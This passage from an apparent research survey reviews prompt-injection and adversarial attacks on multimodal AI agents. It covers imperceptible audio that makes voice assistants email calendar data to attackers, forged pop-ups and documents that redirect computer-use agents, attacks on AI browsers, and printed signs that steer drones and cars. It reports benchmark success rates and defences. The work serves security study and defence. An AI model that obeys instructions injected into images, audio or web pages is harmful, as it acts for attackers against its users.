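A digital recording, like an image, is a long list of numbers, so it can also carry a perturbation. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who gives a voice assistant a recording, perhaps to transcribe a meeting or identify a song. The attacker has altered the recording but can't hear or change the user's request. The attacker also has access to the weights of the model or a closely related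 one.

The attack makes the model write the attacker's instruction into its own response and then follow that instruction as though the user had given it. Added noise tends to sound like electronic hiss, so Chen and colleagues designed their changes to the audio to sound like the echo of a room.

The researchers attacked 13 open models. Three of these could use tools, and the researchers gave them web search, file download, a calendar and email. A trial counted as successful only if the model called the right tool in the right format with the right details. Average success across the different calls and formats ranged from 79% to 96%. In the most demanding test, the model had to read the user's calendar and then email its contents to the attacker. Ultravox did so in 95% of trials, Phi-4-Multimodal in 83% and Voxtral-Mini in 59%. Voxtral-Mini often responded with a confirmation request instead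 of sending the email, which stopped the attack.

The experiments also offer some evidence that continuous inputs help the attacker. Some audio models convert sound into tokens from a fixed list. SpeechGPT, whose list has only 1,000 entries, was by far the hardest to hijack, with success rates of 15% to 42% in tests that didn't involve tools. Models with lists of more than 16,000 entries were about as easy to hijack as those that process sound without converting it to tokens. SpeechGPT differs from the others in other ways too, so the size of its list is a likely but unproven cause of its resistance.

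A longer recording protects the user only a little. The researchers altered 15 seconds of a recording so that a small model would act as if it couldn't hear. This worked in 97% of trials with a one-minute recording and in 58% with a ten-minute one. Altering 30 seconds of the ten-minute recording raised the rate to 89%.

### Transfer to models the attacker cannot inspect

The highest success rates all come from attackers who could compute gradients on the model they attacked, or on a copy of it. The makers of the leading commercial models don't release the weights, so an outsider has to compute the perturbation on an open model and hope it also works on the commercial one.

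An image computed to make one model produce an exact output often fails on other models. Bailey and colleagues tested images computed on LLaVA against another open model, BLIP-2, and vice versa, and succeeded in 0% of trials both times. An image computed on two models together worked on both, with success rates of 99.8% and 80.6%, but failed on a third. Aichberger and colleagues computed a patch for three Llama models, and it failed on a fourth that differed from one of the three only in its final training. They argue that even a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers if agents became as popular as chatbots. That holds only if enough of those agents see the patch and run a model it was computed for.

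Some attacks do transfer to other models. Han and colleagues, whose images only had to change which item an agent selected, report that their attack worked on models they had not used to compute it. Commercial models can also be vulnerable to attacks computed on closely related open models. Chen and colleagues sent their recordings to commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral after computing the attack on open versions of those agents. The recordings triggered unwanted tool calls in 58% of trials on Microsoft's agent and 65% on Mistral's smaller one. On a larger Mistral agent, which has the same audio encoder as the smaller one but a different language model, the rate was 41%. Chen and colleagues had chosen recordings that already worked on their own copies, so a new recording would succeed less often. Even so, when a company sells access to a model and also publishes a close relative,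 attackers can use the published model to develop their attacks.

Attacks on unrelated closed models face two further obstacles. *Grounding-Driven Attack*, a 2026 study of how attacks transfer between models, attributes the weaker results on commercial models to a larger gap between them and the open models used to develop the attacks. *MIRAGE* (2026), which hides its changes in small parts of a web page, reports that transfer is limited and that changes that transfer well tend to be easier to see.

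Attacks that cause wrong descriptions transfer to other models much better than attacks that force exact commands. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), Jia, Qin and colleagues altered photographs so that models would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They computed the changes on five open models and tested them on closed ones. An attack counted as successful if GPT-4o judged the model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the chosen picture sufficiently similar. The average success rate across six commercial models was 75.0%, compared with 0.1% to 58.9% for earlier methods.

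In August 2026, they repeated the test on five newer models and found an average attack success rate of 66.7%. The rate fell from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, and from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to between 55.7% and 61.4% on three versions of GPT-5.6. But it rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, so newer models are not reliably harder to deceive.

Forcing a specific tool call takes more precision than changing what a model perceives. Many different embeddings will make a model describe a dog, and encoders trained on similar pictures tend to place dogs in roughly similar regions. A tool call requires a particular string of tokens, which depends on details of the language model that an outsider can't see. For an attacker without access to a closed model or a closely related one, the more promising way to cause a harmful action is to make the model misperceive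 its input, so that it selects the wrong action. This could produce a wrong purchase, but it is a poor way to make an assistant email a private conversation to a stranger.

Jia and colleagues did not connect the models to tools, so their rates don't measure how often a false description would lead to a wrong action. In Wu and colleagues' web-agent tests, at least half of the successful deceptions did not lead to the action the attacker wanted.

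## Deceptive content on the screens that computer-use agents read

Readable text on a screen can redirect an agent even if the attacker knows nothing about the agent's model. A forged warning only has to be legible and believable, whereas computed images work best against models whose internals the attacker can inspect. The attacker's main difficulty is getting the warning onto a screen the agent reads. Anthropic treats every web page, embedded document, advertisement and script that a browser agent loads as a possible route for an attack.

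### From screenshot to click

Suppose a user asks a computer-use agent to download last month's invoices from a supplier's website. The model receives a screenshot showing a menu, a list of invoices and, in the middle, a grey box with a disk-fault warning and a reset button. It has to interpret the screenshot and choose where to click.

If an attacker drew the grey box, the deception enters through the screenshot. The model can read every word correctly and still choose the wrong action, because it mistakes the box for an operating system message that it must deal with before the invoices. The rest of the step works as the developers intended, and the model clicks the reset button.

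An instruction inside a document reaches the agent the same way, but is harder to avoid because the agent can't skip a document the user asked it to read, as it could close an unneeded pop-up. In one test by Cui and colleagues, the user asked for a summary of a job candidate's recent role and strengths, and the image of the résumé contained a forged compliance notice. The model wrote the summary but also recorded the candidate as a risk, which a user who checked only the summary would have missed.

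The operating system records which program opened each window, but a screenshot doesn't include that record. A real dialog and a picture of one can have identical pixels, and in that case better vision would not help a model tell them apart. A person who doubted a dialog reporting a disk fault could try to drag it beyond the edge of the browser, or open the system settings to see whether the fault is real. An agent could make the same checks, but only if it first suspected that the dialog was fake.

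Some agents also receive a text list of the buttons and links on a web page. An agent could use this list to spot an alert that is only a picture, because the alert's button would be missing from it. The list wouldn't help the agent spot a deceptive pop-up made of working buttons, which any web page can create.

Agents can't ignore all dialogs, because some are genuine and need an answer. Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) tested web agents in *WASP* and found that a genuine Firefox offer to save a password distracted an agent from its task. They had to add instructions to keep it on track.

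A test's realism also depends on how the forgery could have reached the screen. To draw a box over a user's whole desktop, an attacker would normally need software running on that computer, and such software could do damage without an agent. Evtimov and colleagues raise a similar objection to tests in which the attacker controls a shop's checkout page, since that attacker could collect card numbers directly from human customers. A more realistic attacker buys an advertisement, sends an email or posts a comment on a site that other people run.

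### Forged alerts in five settings

MMA-SafetyBench, which Cui and colleagues released in October 2026, is the broadest of these tests. They searched records of harmless tasks for a step where a conflicting instruction could change the agent's next action, then added a forged element to what the agent would see at that step. The element was an Android-style warning on phones, an audit stamp on receipts, and an alert in the last frame the agent retrieved from videos. The forged elements contained instructions to run destructive commands, act outside the user's task or provide private data.

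Nine models were tested on the resulting 1,083 trajectories, which are step-by-step records of tasks. Every model saw the same forgeries, so the comparison is fair, but it leaves out attackers who adapt to the model they are targeting. GPT-5 judged the outputs, and its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 290 of 300 samples.

The table shows averages over the nine models. On web, desktop and mobile screens, the ASR counts only clicks inside the forged element. The broader rate, which Cui and colleagues call the semantic compromise rate, also counts models that accepted the false instruction or failed at their own task.

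| Setting | Trajectories | ASR | Broader rate | ASR, neutral prompt | ASR, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 200 | 43.0% | 59.6% | 37.7% | 12.5% |
| Documents | 200 | 48.9% | 57.7% | 45.3% | 14.1% |
| Mobile | 283 | 51.2% | 70.1% | 46.5% | 15.1% |
| Desktop | 209 | 63.7% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 30.1% |
| Video | 191 | 69.2% | 73.2% | 64.3% | 25.9% |

The ASR on desktop tasks varied widely by model, from 14.4% for Llama 3.2, a small open model, to 84.7% for GLM-4.6V. Resistance to forged content also seems to depend on the setting, since a model that resisted in one could fail in another. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of all on documents, at 21.0%, but one of the higher rates on desktops, at 73.7%. SEED-1.8 had the opposite pattern, with 79.0% on documents and 54.6% on desktops.

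The high averages for desktop and video are based on less varied material than one might expect from the number of trajectories. The 209 desktop trajectories come from 42 tasks, and the 191 video trajectories come from 13 videos. In the document and video settings, the model produced text and didn't click on anything, so a false label or a malicious link in that text does harm only if a person or another program acts on it.

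### What the agents had been told to trust

A serious weakness of the main results is that the agents' standard instructions encouraged them to obey the messages they read. The desktop agent was supposed to trust on-screen prompts without waiting for a person to check them, the mobile agent to deal with urgent system messages immediately, and the document agent to comply with administrative notices in the documents it processed. An agent that clicked on a forged alert under these rules was doing roughly what its developer had asked.

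Cui and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a prompt they call neutral, and the average ASR fell only from 55.2% to 50.6%. The new prompt was somewhat protective, because it told agents not to give pop-ups, alerts and security messages priority over the user's instructions unless the task clearly required it. This makes the 50.6% figure stronger evidence of a real weakness than the original one. The exception may have helped the attacker, though, since a good forgery looks like something the agent has to deal with before it can continue.

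The neutral prompt reduced the rate in 40 of the 45 combinations of model and setting and raised it in five. Four of the five increases were for Llama 3.2, whose desktop rate rose from 14.4% to 35.9%. The neutral prompt also specified exactly how to write a click, which may have helped a weak model hit the forged button. This can't fully explain the increases, because Llama 3.2's rate also rose on documents and video, where it had nothing to click.

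Cui and colleagues got far better results with a much shorter instruction, a safety-priority prompt placed before the standard instructions. It told the model to refuse malicious or illegal activity and to rank this rule above everything that followed. The average ASR fell to 19.5%, and the rate fell in all 45 combinations. The prompt doesn't mention pop-ups or screens, so the models could apparently identify many of the forged requests as harmful once they were told to prioritise safety.

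It is less clear how much the prompt would protect agents in practice. Cui and colleagues report only the ASR for it, so an agent that stopped working would count as having resisted. They also don't measure whether the prompt made agents refuse legitimate requests. Many of their forgeries contained requests for conspicuously dangerous actions, such as wiping a device. A rule against malicious activity would probably help less against a forged request to upload a file or approve a login, which users ask agents to do every day.

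### When a missed click looks like resistance

In one desktop test, a forged login box displayed a request for the agent to authorise access to a database. The model wrote that it would click the button to do so, but gave coordinates outside the button. This counts as a failed attack in the attack success rate (ASR). A developer who looked only at the ASR might conclude that the model was safe, even though a later version that clicked more accurately would hit the button.

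Missed clicks probably explain much of the difference between the two measures. In the three settings where the model has to click a button, the broader rate exceeds the ASR by 17 to 22 percentage points on average. In documents and video, where the model only has to write text, the gaps are 9 and 4 points, respectively.

Counting the additional cases changes how the models compare. On desktop tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's ASR was 33 percentage points lower than GPT-5's, but its broader rate was only 15 points lower. More than half of Claude's apparent advantage came from cases in which the forgery had still affected it. SEED-1.8's rate rises from 54.6% to 86.1% on the broader measure.

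Poor aim is only one possible reason. The broader rate also includes models that abandoned the task, got stuck in a loop or answered in the wrong format, and Cui and colleagues don't report these cases separately. Claude completed 88% of the desktop tasks without an attack, which suggests that it could usually find the right button. Some of its extra cases may have been refusals to continue, which inconvenience the user but are much less dangerous than clicking the attacker's button.

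Llama 3.2 still looks comparatively safe on the broader measure, at 40.7% on desktops compared with 79% or higher for every other model. But without an attack, it also had the lowest success rate of the nine models on ordinary tasks in every setting except desktops, where it had the second lowest.

Its resistance may therefore come more from overlooking the alert than from recognising it as false. Cui and colleagues distinguish models that reject a forgery from models that ignore it, and warn that ignoring it may result more from attention to the task than from any general safety mechanism.

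The benchmark didn't carry out the clicks, so it can't show whether they would have caused harm, or whether an agent would have noticed its mistake in the next screenshot and gone back.

### Whether agents finish the attacker's task

Two earlier benchmarks let agents carry out their actions. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) contains 306 test cases on imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service. The attacker controls a pop-up, a chat message or an email and knows nothing about the user's request or the model. Three language models judged from the record of each run whether the agent had attempted the attacker's task and whether it had completed it. Their majority verdicts matched human labels in 98% of cases for attempts and 95% for completion.

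On the three sites with pop-ups, all six models confined to a web browser attempted the attacker's task in at least 94% of cases, and most completed it in more than 70%. Two Claude models with control of a whole computer were more cautious. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 31.7% of the attacks on the imitation Amazon site and 16.7% on the imitation BBC site. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 4.4% on the Amazon site and none on the BBC site.

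Cao and colleagues attribute this difference to the defences in Anthropic's agent software. However, the two kinds of agent faced different attacks, which weakens the comparison. The order was reversed on Messenger, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 46.2% of attacks with Anthropic's software and 16.7% without it, although Messenger supplied fewer than a tenth of the cases.

Whether the models recognized an attack depended heavily on where the instruction appeared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified about two-thirds of the pop-ups on the imitation Booking.com and BBC sites as attacks, but both Claude models identified fewer than 16% of the malicious emails. An instruction stands out less in an inbox, which is full of requests, than in a pop-up on a news site. The user's task also mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 96.7% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to emails,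 and in 16.7% when the user wanted only a summary. An instruction to send a message stands out less when the agent is already writing messages.

WASP gives the attacker less power. Evtimov and colleagues, mostly at Meta, ran working copies of Reddit and the software-development site GitLab. The attacker could write posts and comments on them like any other user but couldn't create pop-ups. The attacker's 21 goals included deleting a project and gaining access to private code. A language model judged whether the agent had departed from the user's task, and a program checked the final state of the site to determine whether the attacker had achieved the goal.

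Agents began to follow the attacker's instructions in 16% to 86% of cases but achieved the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, working from screenshots, began to follow the instructions in 53.6% of cases and achieved the goal in 3.6%. In one successful attack, the user asked GPT-4o to upvote a post. The agent followed a false link to the account settings, replaced the user's email address with the attacker's and saved the change.

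Evtimov and colleagues call the gap "security through incompetence". Most of the attackers' goals needed several correct steps in a row, and hijacked agents often clicked on something irrelevant or returned to the user's request. The same agents also did poorly on a standard set of harmless tasks. OpenAI's o1 did best, succeeding 21% of the time, while a Claude agent working from screenshots succeeded only 2% of the time. o1 also completed the most attacks, though it read the pages as text.

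Agents in VPI-Bench finished a much larger share of the attacks they began than agents in WASP did. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 53.9% of the Messenger attacks in VPI-Bench and completed 51.3%. The most likely reason for the difference is that the attackers' tasks in WASP required more navigation through unfamiliar menus. Agents' incompetence is only a temporary protection, because developers are working hard to make them more capable.

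WASP's low attack completion rates may also make agents look safer than they are for other reasons. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) notes that an agent can complete one of WASP's user tasks, posting a fixed comment, without reading the text that contains the attack. *ceLLMate* (2025) argues that WASP's fixed attacks have become too weak to test newer models. A low attack completion rate today could therefore mean that a model resists attacks, that it never read them, or that it has learned to recognise an old style of attack.

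The three benchmarks gave different results for defensive instructions. Cui and colleagues found a large benefit, but Cao and colleagues found no consistent effect, with some rates falling and others rising. In WASP, a warning against following instructions on web pages roughly halved the share of cases in which GPT-4o was diverted from its task, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it reduced that share only from 53.6% to 50.0%. The wording, models and attacks all differed, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that works in one test will work in another product.

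### Demonstrations against products

Security researchers have also attacked products that people use. These demonstrations test the actual software and its safeguards, but they usually show only that an attack can work, not how often it would.

In June 2026, the security firm LayerX presented AI browsers with a web page that framed its requests as moves in a game. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, names ChatGPT Atlas and Comet among the affected products. Horne (2026), in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*, reports that all six tools LayerX tested leaked sensitive data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of the month. The agents read the page correctly but let its fictional rules replace their own.

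Coding assistants can also be attacked through images. In July, Sood (2026) reported in *Researchers hid a prompt injection inside a PNG* that a harmless-looking image file could lead such assistants to expose sensitive data. Software projects routinely contain logos, diagrams and screenshots of bugs, and a developer reviewing a stranger's contribution may read the code carefully but barely glance at the images. The assistant may have access to passwords and keys stored on the developer's computer.

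Another attack that month targeted Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, which starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the firm Manifold Security found the assistant didn't check whether a click came from the user. Another browser extension could forge one and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Because the attack relied on a forged click rather than a deceptive image, a model that recognised every false alert would still have been vulnerable.

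Browsers normally enforce the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's data. A browser agent, however, can open both sites and carry information between them. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), a University of Washington study, reports that in four of the seven agentic browsers tested, an injected instruction on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. An instruction in a forum comment could therefore put a user's email at risk.

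### Results for current models

Most of the models in these benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since trained their models to resist injected instructions. The most detailed recent figures are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1. The security company Gray Swan tested the model with 1,804 attacks that had worked in public competitions. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded in 1.0% of cases overall. Graphical interfaces were still the most vulnerable setting, with a success rate of 4.1%, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0% for other tool use.

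Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic published this comparison, although Gray Swan ran the tests. The conditions also weren't quite equal, since Gray Swan tested the other models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

Anthropic also reports a test with an automated attacker that refines its attacks against the test scenarios themselves. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios and succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts (0.07%), one in each of two scenarios. If every attempt had an independent 0.07% chance of success, 200 attempts would succeed at least once about 13% of the time, close to the observed two in 14. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker can send the same email to thousands of inboxes.

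According to VentureBeat, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time in tests published in February 2026. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The corresponding figure for the later Fable 5.1 is 14%. The attackers may not have been equally strong in the two tests, but the difference is large enough to suggest real progress.

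Anthropic tested browser agents in 110 scenarios, with ten attack attempts in each. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with Anthropic's strongest safeguards, which scan incoming content and block suspicious actions. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or its safeguards, so the zero success rate may not hold against attacks that are adapted.

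A benchmark can also become easier as its attacks age. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Its rate was 4.8% in the September results, which included nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks.

Figures from other companies are harder to compare. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections, which arrive in outside content, but that figure isn't specific to screens (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of longer business tasks, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, just as model developers have an interest in low attack success rates. Anthropic has since replaced the model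 it measured in September, as *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) announced on November 9.

The strength of the attacker may matter more than any of these differences. Gray Swan trained its automated attacker for longer and on more varied attacks, which raised the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 in coding tasks from 9.26% to 56.87% without the safeguards that scan for injections. With those safeguards, the stronger attacker's success rate was 12.80%. All the successes against Fable 5.1 came from requests that another filter had passed to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Some attacks did beat Claude Opus 5 itself, however, and the success rate against it rose from 2.68% to 90.93%. Gray Swan built the stronger attacker for coding, so the 0.07% rate for computer use comes from a test without it.

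## Written signs that redirect cars and drones

An attacker may be able to redirect a car or drone with just a printed sign in front of its camera, whereas redirecting a computer-use agent requires getting a forged alert onto its screen. The most detailed test of such signs is CHAI ("command hijacking against embodied AI"), which Burbano and colleagues first posted in October 2025.

### How words in a scene reach the controls

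In the systems studied, a VLM answers a question about the camera images with a short command, such as "brake" or the choice of a roof to land on, and a conventional controller carries it out. Developers are interested in this design because a VLM can apply general knowledge to situations that nobody wrote rules for, such as an emergency landing in an unfamiliar city.

The same language model processes both the developer's prompt and the words on a roadside sign. If the developer asks in the prompt what the vehicle should do, a sign in the picture with an action written on it looks like an answer.

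A written sign can lead a model to drive unsafely even when it still detects the people in its path. In one of the driving scenes, GPT-4o braked for people on a crossing when there was no sign. With the sign in view, it still identified the pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals, but it decided to turn left, which was unsafe because people were crossing. Its stated reason was that the traffic signal and road markings called for the turn. Attacks on object detectors instead interfere with detection. For example, a pattern on a pedestrian's coat might make a detector miss the pedestrian, so the planner drives on because the road seems empty.

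Burbano and colleagues also tried a computed patch on the landing task, using full access to the internals of another model, LLaVA 1.6. A patch covering 5.5% of the image raised the rate of wrong landings from 0% to 10%, and one covering 64% raised it to 40%. The signs did much better without that access. The comparison covers only one patch method, on a model that the main sign experiments didn't use, so it doesn't show that signs always work better than patches.

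### Three tasks and two models

The main experiments used GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a much smaller open model that can run on a vehicle's own hardware. Each model performed three tasks:

- **Landing:** A drone has to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one. The attacker puts a sign on the crowded roof.
- **Driving:** DriveLM, a driving agent, gives the model six camera views and a series of questions about the scene, then asks for an action. The attacker wants a specific wrong action, such as driving on while people are crossing.
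- **Tracking:** CloudTrack, a drone system, uses a detector to find cars and a VLM to check which one matches a description. The attacker labels an ordinary car so that the drone follows it in place of a police car.

The driving images were real street photographs, and the drone images came from a simulator. The researchers added the signs digitally. They used one set of images to develop each sign and another to test whether it worked in new scenes. The whole collection contained just over a hundred images.

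An attack counted as successful only if the model gave the exact output the attacker wanted, so a sign that caused some other dangerous action would count as a failure. Because models sometimes make the mistake the attacker wants even without a sign, the researchers also measured how often that happened.

The table gives the results, along with those of SceneTAP, an earlier method that served as the baseline.

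| Task | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | No sign, new images | CHAI, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing | GPT-4o | 0.00% | 6.25% | 72.75% | 0.00% | 71.38% |
| Landing | InternVL | 15.50% | 26.50% | 66.43% | 21.88% | 52.22% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.22% | 55.67% | 81.78% | 2.08% | 81.92% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.41% | 47.67% | 54.74% | 33.08% | 51.25% |
| Tracking | GPT-4o | 0.00% | 77.00% | 92.00% | 0.00% | 91.00% |
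| Tracking | InternVL | 14.50% | 42.50% | 92.50% | 15.00% | 66.50% |

The signs have a large effect on GPT-4o, and that effect barely changes in new scenes. The results for InternVL are weaker than they first appear. On new driving images, InternVL gave the attacker's command in 33% of cases with no sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points. The rates with and without the sign each have a reported margin of error of about 15 points either way, so their ranges overlap. The attack's success rate against InternVL on the tracking task also fell by 26 points when the scenes changed. Burbano and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's more consistent vulnerability to its better reading ability, which fits the earlier finding that models with better perception respond more to signs of every kind.

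For the driving baseline, the researchers counted as correct whichever command the model gave most often in eleven runs without a sign. The 6.22% for GPT-4o therefore measures how often it departed from its usual answer in the attacker's favour, not how safely it drives.

Only the driving signs clearly give a command, although the study's title refers to commands. The tracking sign misleads the model by falsely labeling a car, and the landing sign does so by giving a false assurance about a roof. In both cases the model reads the words correctly but gives them more weight than the other visual evidence. A model could still accept such descriptions even if it refused all orders from strangers.

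### What makes a sign work

*SceneTAP* (Cao, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack meant to mislead models with text that looks natural in its surroundings. A language model takes a photograph and a question about it, picks a plausible wrong answer, and chooses a surface in the scene where the misleading text could appear. In a preliminary test, text worked best when it was relevant to both the question and the scene, and placing it near the object the question was about made it more effective.

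Cao and colleagues aimed to make the model answer incorrectly rather than to make a vehicle move incorrectly. On a set of questions about driving scenes, their added text raised GPT-4o's error rate by about 26 percentage points, from 47.1% to 73.4%. They also printed the text and photographed it in real settings, but they present only four such cases.

CHAI outperforms SceneTAP partly because it queries the target model repeatedly and keeps what works, whereas SceneTAP plans its text without testing it on the target model. CHAI also doesn't have to make its text look natural, as SceneTAP does. SceneTAP has the advantage of tailoring its text to each image, but this assumes the attacker knows exactly what the camera will capture. When Burbano and colleagues tailored their own landing signs to single images, the success rate on GPT-4o rose to 84.35%, but it fell to 48.44% on new images. A roadside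 attacker can't choose the camera's exact position, so signs developed for several images are the more realistic threat.

A sign's wording mattered more than its appearance. On the landing task, GPT-4o followed a poorly worded sign with adjusted colours in 6.3% of cases, a well-worded sign in plain colours in 25.5%, and a well-worded sign with adjusted colours in 72.75%. Colour also mattered in one driving scene, where GPT-4o stopped for pedestrians when the sign had one colour scheme but drove on when the same word appeared in another.

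The effect of colour is hard to explain if the model simply reads a sign and decides whether to trust it, since changing the colour of a legible sign gives it no more authority. The colours may make the text easier to read from a distance, or they may affect the model's output in a way unrelated to the text's meaning, as a computed pattern does. Alvaro Cardenas, one of the study's leaders, says in UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) that the team doesn't yet understand why the models react as they do.

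In other tests, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English each redirected GPT-4o in a driving scene, so a sign may work even where few passers-by can read it. A false sign also overrode a genuine stop sign in the same view. With digitally added rain, attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 72% of the time for landing and 80% for tracking. The success rates against InternVL were about 10 percentage points higher in the rain than in clear weather on both tasks. Rain is unlikely to make signs more persuasive, so differences of that size may be partly chance.

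### A simulated landing and a car in a hallway

All the results so far come from still images. For a closed-loop test, Burbano and colleagues flew a simulated drone over a city with two neighbouring roofs, one clear and one covered in debris. The drone landed on the clear roof every time when there was no sign, but landed among the debris in 92% of runs when a sign was placed there. The sign had to work as the light, altitude and viewing angle changed during the approach.

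In one of these runs, the sign on one roof led the model to count the lack of a sign against the other roof, which was clear and the better choice. The model explained that the clear roof looked empty but had no sign saying it was safe, whereas the other roof had an explicit statement.

The 92% in the simulation is higher than the 72.75% for still images, but the two aren't directly comparable. The still images showed people on the unsafe roof, while the simulation used debris and repeated one flight path over one pair of roofs. The simulation is good evidence that a wrong answer can lead to a wrong landing, but it gives little indication of how often this would happen over other cities.

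The physical test used a small robot car in a university hallway. A second robot car blocked the way, so the correct command was to stop. The researchers printed signs telling the car to go on and put them either on the obstacle or beside it.

| Position of the sign | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 4.28% | 17.40% |
| On the car ahead | 87.76% | 54.29% |
| Beside the route | 92.50% | 42.14% |

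The signs still worked when printed, in poor light and through the distortion of a real camera. However, the percentages seem to measure commands more than crashes. The paper defines success as a command that makes the car move forward and collide, but the evaluation it describes used photographs taken with the obstacle, the sign and the lighting in different positions. The comparison also used a bare wall or car, so on its own it can't separate the effect of the words from the effect of having any sign there.

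In one case, GPT-4o described the obstacle and the sign, and wrote that the car could hit something if it moved forward. It then wrote that the sign suggested it was safe to proceed, and gave the command to do so. A model's written explanation isn't a reliable record of what caused its decision, but the model can't have overlooked the danger here, because it described the risk of a collision before following the sign.

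### Reading a note and obeying it

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) provide a better measure of this kind of deference in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They photographed a real table with baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and a printed note, then asked three models to plan how a robot arm should sort the items. The 20 misleading notes were not optimized by a search like CHAI's. They succeeded in 27.0% of trials on GPT-4o, 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. The study also included a control that the hallway test lacked, a friendly note with no instruction, which never caused the errors the attacker wanted.

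In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues could therefore split the attack success rate (ASR) into two parts:

ASR ≈ P(model mentions the note) × P(model complies, given that it mentions the note)

GPT-4o mentioned 35.1% of the notes and obeyed 76.7% of those it mentioned, compared with 52.1% and 56.4% for Gemini and 24.2% and 20.7% for Qwen. GPT-4o and Gemini therefore obeyed similar shares of all notes, about 27% and 29%, while Qwen obeyed about 5%. GPT-4o's resistance came mostly from not mentioning the note, which makes it fragile, because a larger or better-placed note might be harder to overlook.

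Notes disguised as messages from an operator, a control system or a safety authority were the most effective, succeeding in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the user had phrased the task. Notes that only labelled a basket or a spot on the table never worked on any model. Surprisingly, GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the user spelled out the full sorting rule. Notes with a different rule worked only when the user had stated a rule for them to replace.

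The models planned from photographs and did not move a physical robot arm. Still, the results suggest that readable text usually redirects a model only if it claims some authority or directly contradicts the user.

### What the attacker has to know

Burbano and colleagues assume that CHAI's attacker knows the model's system prompt, arguing that product documents often disclose such prompts and that others leak. In their 2026 conference slides, they require only that the attacker know the prompt or the task.

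How much this helps depends on the task. Anyone can guess that a drone in trouble is looking for a safe roof. But in the tracking task, the attacker's label has to match the car the police are looking for, and a stranger wouldn't normally know which car that is.

In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who knows little more than the system's name, never sees the user's request and never queries the deployed system. Success rates ranged from 29% to 98% across ten models in simulated navigation, and from 80% to 98% across six models with a camera on a real ground vehicle. These figures suggest the attack doesn't depend on a leaked prompt. But Ling and colleagues counted a success whenever the attacker's chosen word appeared anywhere in the model's output, which is a much looser test than requiring an exact command.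 The models also date from 2024 or earlier.

Their results show that a sign must fill enough of the image to work, a limit that may matter more than the prompt. In a simulated city, GPT-4o followed the text in 92% of trials when the sign filled 13% of the image, in 84% when it filled 5%, and in only 8% when it filled 3%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it in 72% of trials at 13% and in none at 5%. Doubling the distance to a sign cuts its area in the image to a quarter, so one that fills 13% of the view at ten metres fills about 3% at twenty. A sharper camera would extend the range, but a sign of ordinary size may have no effect until the vehicle is close. A car approaching a crossing could already be braking by then, but if the sign made it speed up again, there would be little time to recover.

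The angle of a sign also changes as the camera moves. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, placed objects with text in virtual and real rooms and streets, and report that these objects misled several models along varied camera routes. They measured errors in the models' descriptions of the scene, not in commands. Scene text can cause harm without giving an order. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) studies text that makes a robot's model reason for too long, which delays its response.

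### Newer models and models trained for driving

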